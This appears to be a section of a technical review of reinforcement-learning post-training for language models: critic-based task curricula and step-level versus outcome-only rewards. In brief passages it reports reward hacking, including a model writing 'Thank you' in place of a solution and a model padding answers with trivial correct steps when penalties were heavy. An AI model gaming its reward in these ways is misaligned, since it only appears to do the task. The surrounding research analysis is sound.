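### Early curricula for agents

In 2024, two methods used critics to choose training data for agents. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DigiRL*, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to operate Android devices from screenshots, with another model judging whether it had completed each task. DigiRL has two value functions. The first reads only the instruction $c$ and predicts the chance of success. An attempt's score is its result minus this prediction:

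$$A^{\text{instruct}} = r - V^{\text{instruct}}(c).$$

A success scores 0.8 if its predicted chance was 20%, but 0.1 if it was 90%. Failures score zero or less. DigiRL keeps the highest-scoring attempts, so it favors unexpected successes. It then filters the steps within those attempts using the second value function, which also reads the screen. A step's score combines the final result with the change in predicted success, and DigiRL keeps the step if the score exceeds $1/H$, where $H$ is the maximum number of steps. The model then imitates the remaining steps.

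This filter applies to attempts the agent has already made, so it doesn't reduce interaction with the devices, but it did improve what the agent learned from those attempts. DigiRL reached 71.9% on general tasks and 67.2% on web shopping, compared with 61.5% and 57.8% for filtered imitation, which uses neither value function.

The web shopping ablation partly separates the effects of the two filters. Adding the task filter to filtered imitation made learning about 25% faster, and adding step-level credit improved efficiency by another 12%. In the offline experiments, DigiRL used the step filter without the task filter. It beat filtered imitation 62.8% to 50.7% on general tasks but tied it at 45.8% on web shopping. The task filter therefore seems to account for much of the gain in the online web shopping runs, though those runs also had fresh data.

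Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WebRL*, used the critic before the agent made its attempts. Their agents worked on the WebArena websites, for which only about 1,000 training instructions were available. WebRL repeats these steps in each phase of training:

1. A language model writes new instructions based on tasks the agent has failed.
2. The critic reads each instruction together with the starting page. WebRL keeps the instruction if the predicted chance of success is between 0.05 and 0.75.
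3. GPT-4o removes tasks that can't be completed on these websites.
4. The agent attempts the remaining tasks, and the same critic helps calculate the advantage of each action.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way completed 42.4% of 165 test tasks, compared with 30.3% for DigiRL. But WebRL also changed the update rule and reused successful attempts from earlier phases. In the curriculum ablation, the model trained only on the first phase's instructions, learned more slowly and reached a lower final score. Because this ablation removed all the new tasks, it doesn't show whether the critic chose them well. A better test would keep the same number of new tasks but choose them at random.

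WebRL's critic also learned from imperfect labels. The judge that labeled attempts as successes or failures was right about 80% of the time, so a task could seem easy just because the judge had marked failures as successes. Qi and colleagues did test selection by moderate difficulty separately for the reused attempts, measuring difficulty by the agent's confidence in its past actions. Selecting actions of intermediate confidence gave 31.5% success after one phase, compared with 29.1% without selection, a difference of four tasks.

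### Predicting success instead of measuring it

Mathematics training sets already contain thousands of problems, so the main task is to choose among them. The most direct way is to have the model attempt each problem and measure how often it succeeds. DAPO's "dynamic sampling" discards groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and samples more prompts until the batch is full. For problems with a 5% success rate, this takes about 24 attempts for every 8 it keeps.

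*SPEED-RL* (2025) reduces the waste by first generating four to eight responses per prompt, then generating the rest only for prompts that look informative. If it screens with four responses and drops every prompt where all four are right or all four are wrong, it stops early on 81% of the prompts with a 5% success rate. It still has to generate those four responses, though, and generation usually takes most of the time in this kind of training.

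Gao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training*, replace these trial attempts with a value model that predicts the chance of success from the prompt. Their method, PCL, selects prompts with a prediction near 50% and keeps updating the value model as the policy changes. The value model is an addition to the usual training setup, since most current methods have no critic (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*).

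PCL found prompts of intermediate difficulty 12.1 times faster than filtering by trial attempts on the MATH dataset, and 16.9 times faster on DeepScaleR, another set of mathematics problems. These speedups apply only to finding the prompts. If that step had taken half of the total training time, a 12.1-fold speedup would make the whole run about 1.8 times faster. Gao and colleagues report that PCL either performed best or needed much less time to match the other methods.

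They also found that prompts with a success rate of about 50% gave the most improvement per sample, but targeting that rate is still only a rule of thumb. *Actor-Curator* (2026) instead trains its selector to favor problems that improve the policy. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it reached higher peak scores than PCL and uniform sampling within 100 training steps.

### Reusing the policy's critic

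If training already includes a critic, selecting prompts doesn't require another model. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one critic both to assign token-level credit and to choose prompts. Rewards are +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the critic's prediction $V$ before the first token corresponds to a success rate of $p_c = (V+1)/2$, clipped between 0 and 1.

S3AC combines this prediction with past results. If the model has solved a prompt $S$ times in $N$ attempts, the estimate is

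$$\hat p = \frac{S + 3p_c}{N + 3}.$$

The critic's prediction thus counts as much as three attempts. It fully determines the estimate for a new prompt, but only 27% of the estimate after eight attempts. Both counts shrink by 1% with each batch so that old results gradually lose influence. S3AC then accepts the prompt with probability

$$a_{\min} + (1-a_{\min})\,4\hat p(1-\hat p),$$

where the minimum $a_{\min}$ is usually 0.3. Suppose the critic predicts −0.6 for a new prompt, which means a 20% chance of success. S3AC accepts it 75% of the time. If the model then solves it in four of eight attempts, the estimate rises to 42% and the acceptance rate to 98%. The selection is fairly gentle, since even a prompt with an estimated success rate of 5% is accepted 43% of the time.

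Shen and colleagues compared this rule with uniform sampling, using the same starting models and the same training recipe in each pair. The figures are average benchmark scores at the best checkpoint:

| Model and attempts per prompt | Uniform sampling | S3AC's selection |
|---|---|---|
| 35B, eight attempts | 79.0 | 80.5 |
| 35B, one attempt | 74.4 | 76.9 |
| 1.5B, sixteen attempts | 30.9 | 31.1 |
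| 1.5B, one attempt | 30.2 | 30.4 |

Both versions use token-level credit from a critic, so finer credit can't explain the difference. The gains are clearest with the larger model, where the lead lasted through the later part of training. The gains with the smaller model are tiny, and there were no repeated training runs to show how much scores vary by chance. The comparison also doesn't show how much the critic contributes to selection, because counting past successes alone might work almost as well.

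The other results suggest that the critic matters more for assigning credit than for selecting prompts. With eight attempts per prompt, an improved version of GRPO scored 76.4 on the 35-billion-parameter model. S3AC with uniform sampling scored 2.6 points higher, and selecting prompts added another 1.5. On a 397-billion-parameter model, S3AC with uniform sampling scored 87.3, compared with 85.1 for the improved GRPO. The two methods also differed in other ways, so these gaps are only rough estimates of what credit assignment contributes.

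Selection reduced the number of attempts that S3AC discarded because all the answers in a group agreed. But S3AC still took 27–40% more time per policy update than the improved GRPO because it had to train and run the critic. The savings from selection therefore offset some of the time spent on a critic that is already in use, but may not justify adding one. All the tests were reasoning tasks in mathematics, science and related subjects, and none involved multi-turn agents.

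Choosing prompts also changes what training optimizes. Uniform sampling weights a given gain in success rate equally on every prompt. Under S3AC's rule with one attempt per prompt, raising the success rate on one prompt from 40% to 60% counts almost twice as much as raising it on another from 80% to 100%. All gains still count, because the acceptance rate never falls to zero, but training puts less weight on making the model fully reliable on problems it can mostly solve.

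### Training the critic before it selects

A critic used to choose tasks learns how difficult they are from the model's attempts, but it also determines which tasks the model attempts. If it wrongly predicts a 1% chance of success for a useful task, a strict cutoff like WebRL's excludes that task, and only results on similar tasks can then correct the error. S3AC's minimum acceptance rate ensures that the model sometimes attempts such tasks. S3AC also samples uniformly for the first 40 policy updates and phases in its selection rule over the next 80.

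Another remedy is to train the critic before the policy starts to change. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) introduced this "value pretraining" for credit assignment, not for task selection. It traced PPO's failure on long reasoning partly to a new critic's poor initial predictions, which made the model stop reasoning at length. Its method, VC-PPO, first samples responses from the unchanged policy and trains the critic on their actual returns.

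*VAPO* (2025) uses the same procedure until the critic's loss is low and its predictions explain enough of the variation in returns. VAPO and VC-PPO both use a decay factor of 1 for the critic's training targets, while VC-PPO uses 0.95 for the policy's advantages. The critic therefore learns its predictions at early tokens, including the one used for task selection, directly from the final result. ArCHer's critic-only iterations had a similar purpose, and SAO also relies on extensive pretraining.

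The initial policy's attempts don't cover everything the critic will have to evaluate later. In one of Shen and colleagues' experiments, only 5.0% of the initial policy's responses above 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 updates. A critic trained only on the initial policy's attempts could learn that long responses nearly always fail. Shen and colleagues therefore pretrained the critic on attempts by policies of different strengths, which made it more accurate early in training and raised the final average from 79.9 to 80.8. That critic also trained on five times as many attempts, so the gain may not come from their variety alone.

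Such mixed data could make a critic worse at choosing tasks, because a critic that has learned from stronger policies may overestimate the current model's chances of success until training on fresh attempts corrects it. S3AC's experiment measured how pretraining affected overall performance, but not how it affected the quality of the selected prompts.

The critic's initial weights also affect its early training. The critic is usually a pretrained language model with a new output layer, whose predictions are random at first. In S3AC, making this layer's initial weights much smaller reduced the critic's average loss over its first 20 updates from 0.72 to 0.45. By the end of pretraining, the losses were closer, at 0.24 versus 0.21.

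Even a well-trained critic may be unable to judge some tasks. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) argues that a critic that outputs a number after one pass through the network can't represent some value functions, because calculating them takes too many steps. For example, predicting whether a model will solve a difficult problem may require working through much of it. The paper proposes a generative critic, which writes text before giving its estimate. Generating that text would use some of the compute that selection is meant to save.

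The difficulty of agent tasks is also hard to predict from their descriptions. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, tried to predict it for 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks, using features such as a language model's uncertainty while reading a written analysis of the task. The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.40 when the predictor had trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.23 on new benchmarks. They estimate that prediction uses about 1/25 as many tokens as attempting each task ten times. Their predictor estimates difficulty for agents in general, so a critic trained on one agent's results could be more accurate.

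### When the policy outruns the critic

A critic's predictions go out of date as the policy improves. Suppose the model's success rate on a problem has risen from 50% to 95%, but the critic still predicts 50%. The problem keeps the highest priority, although two thirds of its eight-attempt groups now give no signal because every attempt succeeds. The critic also still rates problems that have only just become solvable as impossible. A lagging critic therefore tends to select tasks that are too easy, at least while the policy is improving.

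To help the critic keep up with the policy, S3AC trains it at five times the policy's learning rate and uses each batch twice for the critic but once for the policy. The latest critic also rescores the waiting prompts after each batch. The recorded successes adjust more slowly, because a result still has 37% of its original weight after 100 batches, and 100 batches is more than half of a typical run on the 35-billion-parameter model. Shen and colleagues did not test how much performance drops if the critic is updated less often.

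Methods that track success rates without a critic face the same problem. *CurES* (2025) resets its difficulty estimates at the start of each training iteration because their errors grow as the policy changes. *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (2026) assumes that difficulty drifts over time, so its estimate for a prompt becomes less certain when the model hasn't attempted that prompt for a while. Its predictions were consistently more accurate than those of MoPPS, an earlier tracker that assumes a fixed success rate and gradually discounts old results.

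A tracker that handles each prompt separately can't use results on one problem to update its estimate for another. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) points out that such a tracker's estimates are reliable only for prompts the model has attempted often. The paper replaces the separate estimates with one small model for all prompts, which does something close to what a critic does without requiring a full value model.

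### Curricula without a critic

*Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) also shares information between related problems, but does so by arranging them in a tree. It uses the policy's internal representations to put similar problems on the same branch. For each problem and branch, its method, BMC, stores an estimate of how much the rewards vary between attempts, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. To choose each problem for the batch, BMC starts at the root, draws a random value from each branch's estimate, and follows the branch with the highest draw. It repeats this until it reaches a problem.

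BMC also adapts quickly to surprising results. If a new observation is $s$ standard deviations from the estimate, BMC multiplies the weight of the old evidence by $e^{-s^2}$. Suppose the estimate is 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the old evidence has a weight of 10. If the next observation is 0.2, the estimate falls to 0.29. An ordinary weighted average would fall only to 0.75.

BMC and a simpler version without the tree both produced about 40% more prompts with mixed results than uniform sampling, and learned faster on the training problems. Unlike dynamic sampling, they took little extra time. But no method was best on every test, and uniform sampling did well on some competition problems. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that selecting by difficulty alone isn't enough, because the kinds of problems the model practices also matter. This also applies to a critic that selects every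 problem with a predicted success rate near 50%, since they may all be of the same common type.

Training on easy problems before hard ones is even less reliable. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) compares this order with random order and a mixed schedule. Easy-to-hard training had the highest accuracy on Sudoku, 20.5% compared with 16.4% for random order. On programming problems, random order reached 60.7%, compared with 58.0% for easy-to-hard training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a more flexible method, AdaRFT, which measures each problem's difficulty once with a reference model, then raises or lowers the target difficulty according to how often the current policy succeeds.

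A trainer can also make a hard problem easier by changing where the model starts. In *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the model part of a correct solution and ask it to finish. If a problem has ten steps and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, it solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If it starts just before the last step, it succeeds half the time. Once it has learned that step, it can start one step earlier.

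Giving the model the first steps of a correct solution also makes credit more precise without a process reward model. If the model fails after receiving the first eight correct steps, the mistake must be in what it wrote afterwards. On eight reasoning tasks with Llama 2 7B, this method, R3, scored 4.1 points higher on average than ordinary reinforcement learning. Because R3 combines a curriculum with finer credit, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the gain.

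But most of R3's gain came from mixing starting points from the whole solution throughout training, not from moving the starting point backward. When Xi and colleagues moved it backward in strict stages, performance dropped at each change of stage, and the final results were only slightly better than those of ordinary reinforcement learning.

More recent theory supports the general idea. *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* proves that, under certain conditions, gradually removing hints reduces the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial. In its experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, these curricula generally outperformed direct GRPO training. But R3 needs a correct solution for each problem, and in agent tasks it would also need an environment that can be reset.

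## When do step-level rewards beat outcome-only rewards in mathematics and logic?

Step scores can help pick the best of many finished solutions or help train the model that writes them, but evidence for one use is often mistaken for evidence for the other. The case for using them to pick solutions has been strong since 2023. Their value in training is harder to judge because the results depend on who scores the steps, how the scores enter the reward, and how good the outcome-only baseline is.

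The best-known evidence for step-level rewards comes from choosing among sampled solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) trained a process reward model on about 800,000 human labels for individual steps, then used it to choose one of 1,860 sampled solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. Its choice was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for majority voting. The model that wrote the solutions stayed fixed, so the experiment did not test whether step-level rewards improve training.

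A scorer has to be more reliable for training than for choosing among finished solutions. Choosing doesn't change what the model writes, whereas training pushes the model toward whatever the scorer overrates. This is how PURE's model came to write "Thank you" in place of a solution.

### DeepSeek's objections

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), which describes a reasoning model trained largely with rule-based rewards for correct answers, lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. General reasoning has no obvious unit that counts as one step. Judging a step is also hard, since models label steps unreliably and people can't label enough of them. A learned reward model also makes reward hacking more likely, and retraining it takes compute and complicates the pipeline. The DeepSeek team found such models good at reranking answers, but their benefit in large-scale training was too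 small to justify the extra compute. The team published no numbers for this comparison.

The judgment was a change of course. In *DeepSeekMath*, a year earlier, GRPO with step rewards had outperformed GRPO with outcome rewards.

DeepSeek has since returned to judging the reasoning itself, though not step by step. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025) trains a verifier to find flaws in proofs and grade them, and a second checker to confirm that the flaws are real. The grade is the reward for the model that writes the proofs. This addresses the problem of right answers reached by bad reasoning, but because each proof gets a single grade, credit assignment within the proof is still left to the policy gradient.

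### Better estimates of a step's value

The most conservative approach keeps the outcome reward and changes only how training divides it among steps. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) does this by having the current policy generate several continuations from each step boundary. Their average reward estimates the chance of success from that point, and a step's advantage is the change in this estimate. On MATH and GSM8K, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, VinePPO outperformed PPO and reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that PPO's learned critic barely beat chance at ranking alternative steps.

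These estimates are noisy, like other measured step effects. With nine continuations at each boundary and a success rate of about 50%, the estimate of a step's advantage has a standard error of 24 percentage points, so an effect of 10 points is detectable only across many solutions.

*Bringing Value Models Back* replaces the continuations with its generative critic. The method, GenAC, cuts a solution into segments of about 120 tokens. After each one, the critic writes a short analysis and gives the chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10. If $\hat v$ is this estimate on a scale from 0 to 1 and $r$ is the eventual result, the critic's own reward is

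$$1 - (r - \hat v)^2,$$

which is highest on average when $\hat v$ equals the true chance of success. The prompt also gives the critic the policy's size and its recent average reward.

This critic was clearly better than an ordinary one of the same size. Given two candidate segments, it picked the more promising one 71.1% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the ordinary critic and 50% for guessing. With eight candidates, the figures were 33.2%, 20.4% and 12.5%. Training on actual results mattered more than general ability. GPT-5, with the same prompt but no such training, had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. A strong model may recognize a mistake without being able to predict whether a particular weaker model will recover from it.

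The effect on the policy was much smaller. After 200 training steps with Qwen3-8B-Base, GenAC averaged 51.9% on six mathematics tests, compared with 50.9% for PPO with an ordinary pretrained critic and 50.0% for GRPO. The GenAC result comes from a single run, while the other two are averages over three runs each. GenAC beat the best PPO run by 0.7 points. About 90% of its lead over GRPO came from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which are both small tests. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, GenAC and GRPO differed by 0.1 points.

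### Rewards from a model's own probabilities

PRIME, from *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), avoids step labels. It trains a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, to predict only whether whole solutions are correct. The prediction is built from a sum over tokens, so each term can serve as that token's reward:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}.$$

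The second model keeps learning from new results as the policy changes, which makes its rewards harder to hack. But as with the fitted rewards of Jia and colleagues, the rewards for individual steps can be wrong even when their total is correct.

Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, use the policy's own probabilities instead of a second model. Their method, SPRO, sums $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the start of a solution to token $t$. It then subtracts the average of this sum at the same position in the other attempts and adds the result to GRPO's advantage.

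They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with all three methods for 432 steps. The average covers five mathematics tests and two programming tests:

| Method | MATH | OlympiadBench | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.0% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 66.4% | 30.7% | 32.3% |
| PRIME | 72.2% | 29.0% | 33.4% |
| SPRO | 74.2% | 39.1% | 36.6% |

PRIME scored 1.1 points higher than GRPO overall but slightly lower on both programming tests. SPRO scored 4.3 points higher than GRPO, so its reported gain of 12.9% must be relative. Solutions from the SPRO-trained model were also nearly a third shorter than GRPO's, and SPRO matched GRPO's accuracy with 29% of the GPU hours.

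It is less clear that SPRO finds the steps that matter. It relies on the argument that every language model is the optimal policy for some reward function, but that function need not be the task's. In practice, the term SPRO adds is the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model, summed over the text so far and with its sign reversed, so it favors text that training has already made more likely. Comparing attempts at the same token position is also crude, since token 300 may be part of the setup in one attempt and part of the answer in another.

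The ablation shows that the details affect stability. Without the running sum and the comparison by position, accuracy collapsed to 11% by step 160. With the running sum alone, it collapsed by step 412. Wu and colleagues did not test an uninformative term of the same size, so the gain could come from something other than credit assignment. Ma and colleagues did run such a test, by shuffling FACTOR's action credits.

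### Penalties for steps that a judge marks wrong

A more direct approach uses a large general model to find the mistakes. *CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives each finished solution to a judge model with 70 or 72 billion parameters, which lists the wrong steps in one pass. The judge does this four times, and a vote across the four lists decides which steps count as wrong. If $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, each token gets a reward of $2r$, minus 1 if it belongs to a wrong step.

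A token in a correct solution therefore earns 2 or 1, and a token in a failed solution earns 0 or −1. CAPO then normalizes these rewards over all the tokens in the group, which gives a signal even when every attempt fails. If a fifth of the tokens in such a group belong to wrong steps, those tokens get an advantage of −2 and the others get +0.5, whereas GRPO would give them all zero.

Xie and colleagues report these averages on three or four mathematics tests, with two voting rules:

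| Model | Supervised training | GRPO | CAPO, majority vote | CAPO, unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 12.5% | 13.4% | 13.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.9% | 28.8% | 30.1% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3-3B | 18.4% | 21.6% | 23.7% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 31.2% | 34.8% | 33.7% |

CAPO outperformed GRPO with every model, but GRPO was a weak baseline. It failed to improve either Qwen model after supervised training. Half of the 3.6-point gain with the largest model came from AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 3.6% to 10.8%, or about two more problems solved. The better voting rule differed by model, so picking the better result for each model slightly overstates CAPO's performance.

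The judge is about ten times the size of the largest policy, so it may be passing on knowledge the policy lacks. But using a language model to judge only the final answer did not help the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 31.1%. This makes it more plausible that the marks on individual steps contributed.

### When every attempt fails

Outcome-only training has its clearest weakness on problems the model never solves. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,500 mathematics problems on which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed at least 64 times in a row. In more than 60% of the failed solutions, the first mistake came after the fiftieth step, so an outcome-only penalty would fall mostly on sound reasoning.

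In their method, the model compares its failed solution with a reference solution, finds its first mistake and writes a replacement for that one step. The replacement is usually under 200 tokens, while full solutions average nearly 7,000. On 334 of the hardest problems, Yang and colleagues tested what happened when the model continued from different points:

| Starting point | Problems solved at least once |
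|---|---|
| The beginning | 40 |
| Just before the mistake | 31 |
| Just after the mistake | 29 |
| After a replacement written without the reference solution | 47 |
| After a replacement written with the reference solution | 80 |

The second and third rows matter for step-level rewards. Removing the mistake and trying again helped with only two more problems, because the model's next attempt at that step was usually no better. Penalizing the wrong step would train the model to avoid it but wouldn't supply a correct step to replace it. The paper also gives success rates per attempt, but these are inconsistent with the counts. Solving 29 problems with 32 attempts at each requires a rate of at least 0.27%, but the reported rate is 0.07%.

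InT then trains the model to imitate the correct part of each failed solution plus the replacement step, before running ordinary outcome-only GRPO. It therefore prepares a model for outcome rewards rather than providing a step-level reward. On four held-out competition sets, GRPO alone averages 32.0 and InT followed by GRPO averages 34.9. The paper reports a larger gap, with averages of 28.3 and 33.7, because it includes the reward on the training problems. On the IMO-AnswerBench problems, the reported gain of nearly 14 points is over the untrained model, and GRPO alone accounts for 11.8 of those points.

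InT had reference solutions, which GRPO alone did not. Two other ways of using such solutions did worse than InT. Giving the model the beginning of a solution as a hint during training averaged 29.9, and imitating whole reference solutions before GRPO averaged 21.2. Yang and colleagues did not compare InT with a process reward model because no good one existed for Qwen3.

### The logic puzzles where process rewards failed

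Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, report the broadest failure of step-level rewards. They built two sets of puzzles. One gives a chain of price comparisons between restaurant dishes and asks for one dish's price. The other gives if-then rules and asks whether a conclusion follows. In about half of the puzzles, a missing or altered premise makes the conclusion impossible to derive, and the model should recognize this.

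With outcome rewards alone, all three Qwen models learned to answer "Unknown" to every price puzzle. They scored exactly 50%, getting all the unanswerable puzzles right and all the others wrong. GRPO has trouble correcting this behavior because a model that always gives the same answer leaves no differences in correctness within a group to learn from.

Liu and colleagues tried to fix this with process rewards, splitting the reasoning by sentence, by line or by explicit step tags. They tried separate rewards for the reasoning and the answer, as well as weighted mixtures. The scores came from a language-model judge, the uncertainty of the model's predictions, or a program that compared intermediate values with the true ones. None of these gave a useful signal on either set of puzzles with any of the models, which had 0.6 to 3 billion parameters.

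This is important negative evidence, especially because an exact check of intermediate values should be about as reliable as a step scorer can get. But the paper reports no scores or training curves for these attempts, so we can't tell whether a badly chosen weight caused some of the failures.

Two other remedies did work, both with outcome rewards. The first, ANCHOR, adds a correct derivation to each group of five attempts and treats it as if the model had written it. If all five attempts fail and rewards are 1 or 0, the correct derivation gets an advantage of about +2.2 and each failure gets −0.4. The second trains on easier puzzles first:

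| Puzzle type and model size | GRPO | ANCHOR | GRPO, easy puzzles first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, 0.6B | 50.0% | 60.6% | 50.0% |
| Prices, 1.7B | 50.0% | 99.3% | 97.1% |
| Prices, 3B | 50.0% | 65.7% | 94.1% |
| Rules, 0.6B | 61.0% | 83.0% | 87.0% |
| Rules, 1.7B | 78.3% | 86.0% | 90.7% |
| Rules, 3B | 50.3% | 78.3% | 89.0% |

The last column reports training with the same kind of reward as the first. Outcome-only training was enough for the two larger models once they had a starting point from which they sometimes succeeded. Together with InT's results, this suggests that a model that almost never succeeds benefits more from seeing correct steps, or from easier problems, than from scores on its own wrong steps.

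### A small model on school mathematics

The largest gap in favor of process rewards comes from the smallest model. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K using GRPO. The process reward is the share of steps whose calculations match the reference solution, with a penalty for writing more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference.

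| Weight on process reward | Weight on outcome reward | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |

The test set has 1,319 problems, so chance in the choice of problems could explain a gap of perhaps 4 points, but not 10. However, each result comes from a single run, so chance in training could also affect the scores. Palandye and colleagues interpret the low score in the last row as a conflict between the two signals, but a bad training run could also have produced it. If single runs can vary by that much, the 10-point gap is less reliable too.

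More accurate answers did not come with better reasoning. On a sample of 45 problems, only 22% of the process-only model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for outcome-only training and 60% for the 0.9 mixture. The process-only model also had a lower share of correct steps than the outcome-only model (64% against 77%), even though its reward measured that share. The sample is small, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model learned to reason more carefully.

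The experiment also doesn't test credit assignment within a solution, because the process reward is one number per attempt, which GRPO applies to every token. The experiment changed how much information that number contained. An attempt with four correct steps out of five now scores better than one with none, so groups in which every final answer is wrong can still produce an update.

### How much weight step scores should get

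An ablation in CAPO shows that a step scorer can help or harm depending on the size of the penalty for each wrong step. The experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and gave 2 points for a correct answer. A penalty of 1 gave an average of 30.2% on three mathematics tests, and a penalty of 2 gave 29.5%. A penalty of 5 gave 26.2%, below the 28.8% for GRPO without any step signal. Under heavy penalties, the model wrote long solutions full of simple, correct steps and got fewer answers right.

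*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) introduces PROGRS, which combines a process reward model's step scores into one score per attempt and adds it to the advantage from the outcome. Wrong solutions often score well because they read smoothly, so PROGRS first subtracts the average score of the wrong attempts from each wrong attempt's score. In one example, a fluent but wrong solution scored 0.736 and the wrong attempts averaged 0.643, so its bonus shrank to 0.093.

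With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and eight attempts per problem, the results were:

| Reward | MATH-500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 68.4% | 30.7% |
| Outcome plus raw process score | 67.8% | 32.2% |
| Outcome plus centered process score | 74.9% | 35.6% |

The raw scores lowered accuracy slightly on MATH-500 but raised the average over all six tests. Centering helped much more, perhaps partly because it also strengthens the outcome signal. Correct attempts keep their full process score while wrong ones average zero, so the gap between right and wrong attempts grows. The paper does not compare PROGRS with outcome-only training with a larger reward for correct answers. It is also unclear whether the ten runs behind each figure are separate training runs or repeated evaluations.

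### Where the gains depend on the setting

The main results side by side show no simple relationship with model size or accuracy. The tests differ from row to row, so only the two scores within a row are comparable:

| Source of step information | Policy size | Outcome only | With step information | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 7B | 32.3 | 33.4 | A second model that learns alongside the policy |
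| SPRO | 7B | 32.3 | 36.6 | Almost nothing extra |
| CAPO | 7B | 31.2 | 34.8 | A 72B judge |
| InT | 4B | 32.0 | 34.9 | Reference solutions |
| Generative critic | 8B | 50.0 | 51.9 | A critic that writes text |
| Share of correct steps | 0.5B | 53.8 | 63.7 | Reference solutions |
| PROGRS | 1.5B | 31.5 | 35.6 | A 7B process reward model |
| PROGRS | 7B | 42.6 | 42.1 | The same 7B process reward model |

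The PROGRS rows use the stronger of two outcome-only baselines. In the smaller comparison, this baseline made twice as many attempts per problem.

**Quality of the step scorer** has the best experimental support. GenAC and PPO with an ordinary critic use the same optimization method, so comparing them isolates the effect of better value estimates, though GenAC was run only once. CAPO's results also improved as the number of critiques per solution rose from two to eight. The PROGRS rows suggest that the benefit depends on the scorer's ability relative to the policy's. A 7-billion-parameter scorer helped a 1.5-billion-parameter policy but gave no average gain to a 7-billion-parameter one. The two policies also differed in starting ability, so this comparison is only suggestive. In *Rewarding Progress*, a prover smaller than the policy worked well, but it estimated progress from actual continuations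 instead of judging correctness.

The evidence partly supports **base success rate** as a factor. The logic puzzle experiments directly demonstrate that an easier starting point can make outcome-only training work after it has failed. InT shows that correcting a step can lead to solutions for problems the model had never solved. But none of these experiments compares the same model trained with and without step rewards on problem sets of different difficulty. The claim that step rewards help most on hard problems therefore relies on comparisons between papers, and the failure of process rewards on the logic puzzles is evidence against it.

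**Longer solutions** should in theory benefit more from step-level rewards, because a single outcome reward applies to more decisions. The evidence for this is weak. The largest gain came on GSM8K, where reference solutions have at most 11 steps. GenAC's lead grew during training as its solutions lengthened from about 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, but the policy was also improving. Ordinary critics become less reliable as the policy moves away from its starting point, which could also explain the growing lead. None of these papers varies only the length while keeping the problems and the scorer fixed, which a proper test would require.

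**Extra compute** is often left out of comparisons. *Bringing Value Models Back* estimates that GenAC needs 2.1 times as much arithmetic per iteration as PPO and 3.8 times as much as GRPO, while VinePPO with four continuations per segment would need 4.3 times as much as PPO. These estimates are for one set-up, and VinePPO can still train faster because it needs fewer iterations. By the same accounting, running CAPO's 72-billion-parameter judge once on a solution takes about twice as much arithmetic as all of GRPO's computation on that solution for a 7-billion-parameter policy. Neither the GenAC paper nor the CAPO paper compares its method with GRPO given the same total compute, which GRPO could use for more attempts per problem or longer training. The SPRO paper does report GPU hours, and its method still comes out ahead.

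**The strength of the outcome-only baseline** varies so much between papers that it could explain many of the differences in their results. CAPO's baseline learned nothing on the Qwen models, while GenAC beat a well-tuned baseline by only 1.9 points. On much larger models, the S3AC critic from Shen and colleagues also beat an improved version of GRPO. Other parts of the algorithm differed too, but this result suggests that finer credit can still help when the model and the baseline are both strong. Both GenAC and S3AC kept the reward outcome-only and used a critic to divide it.

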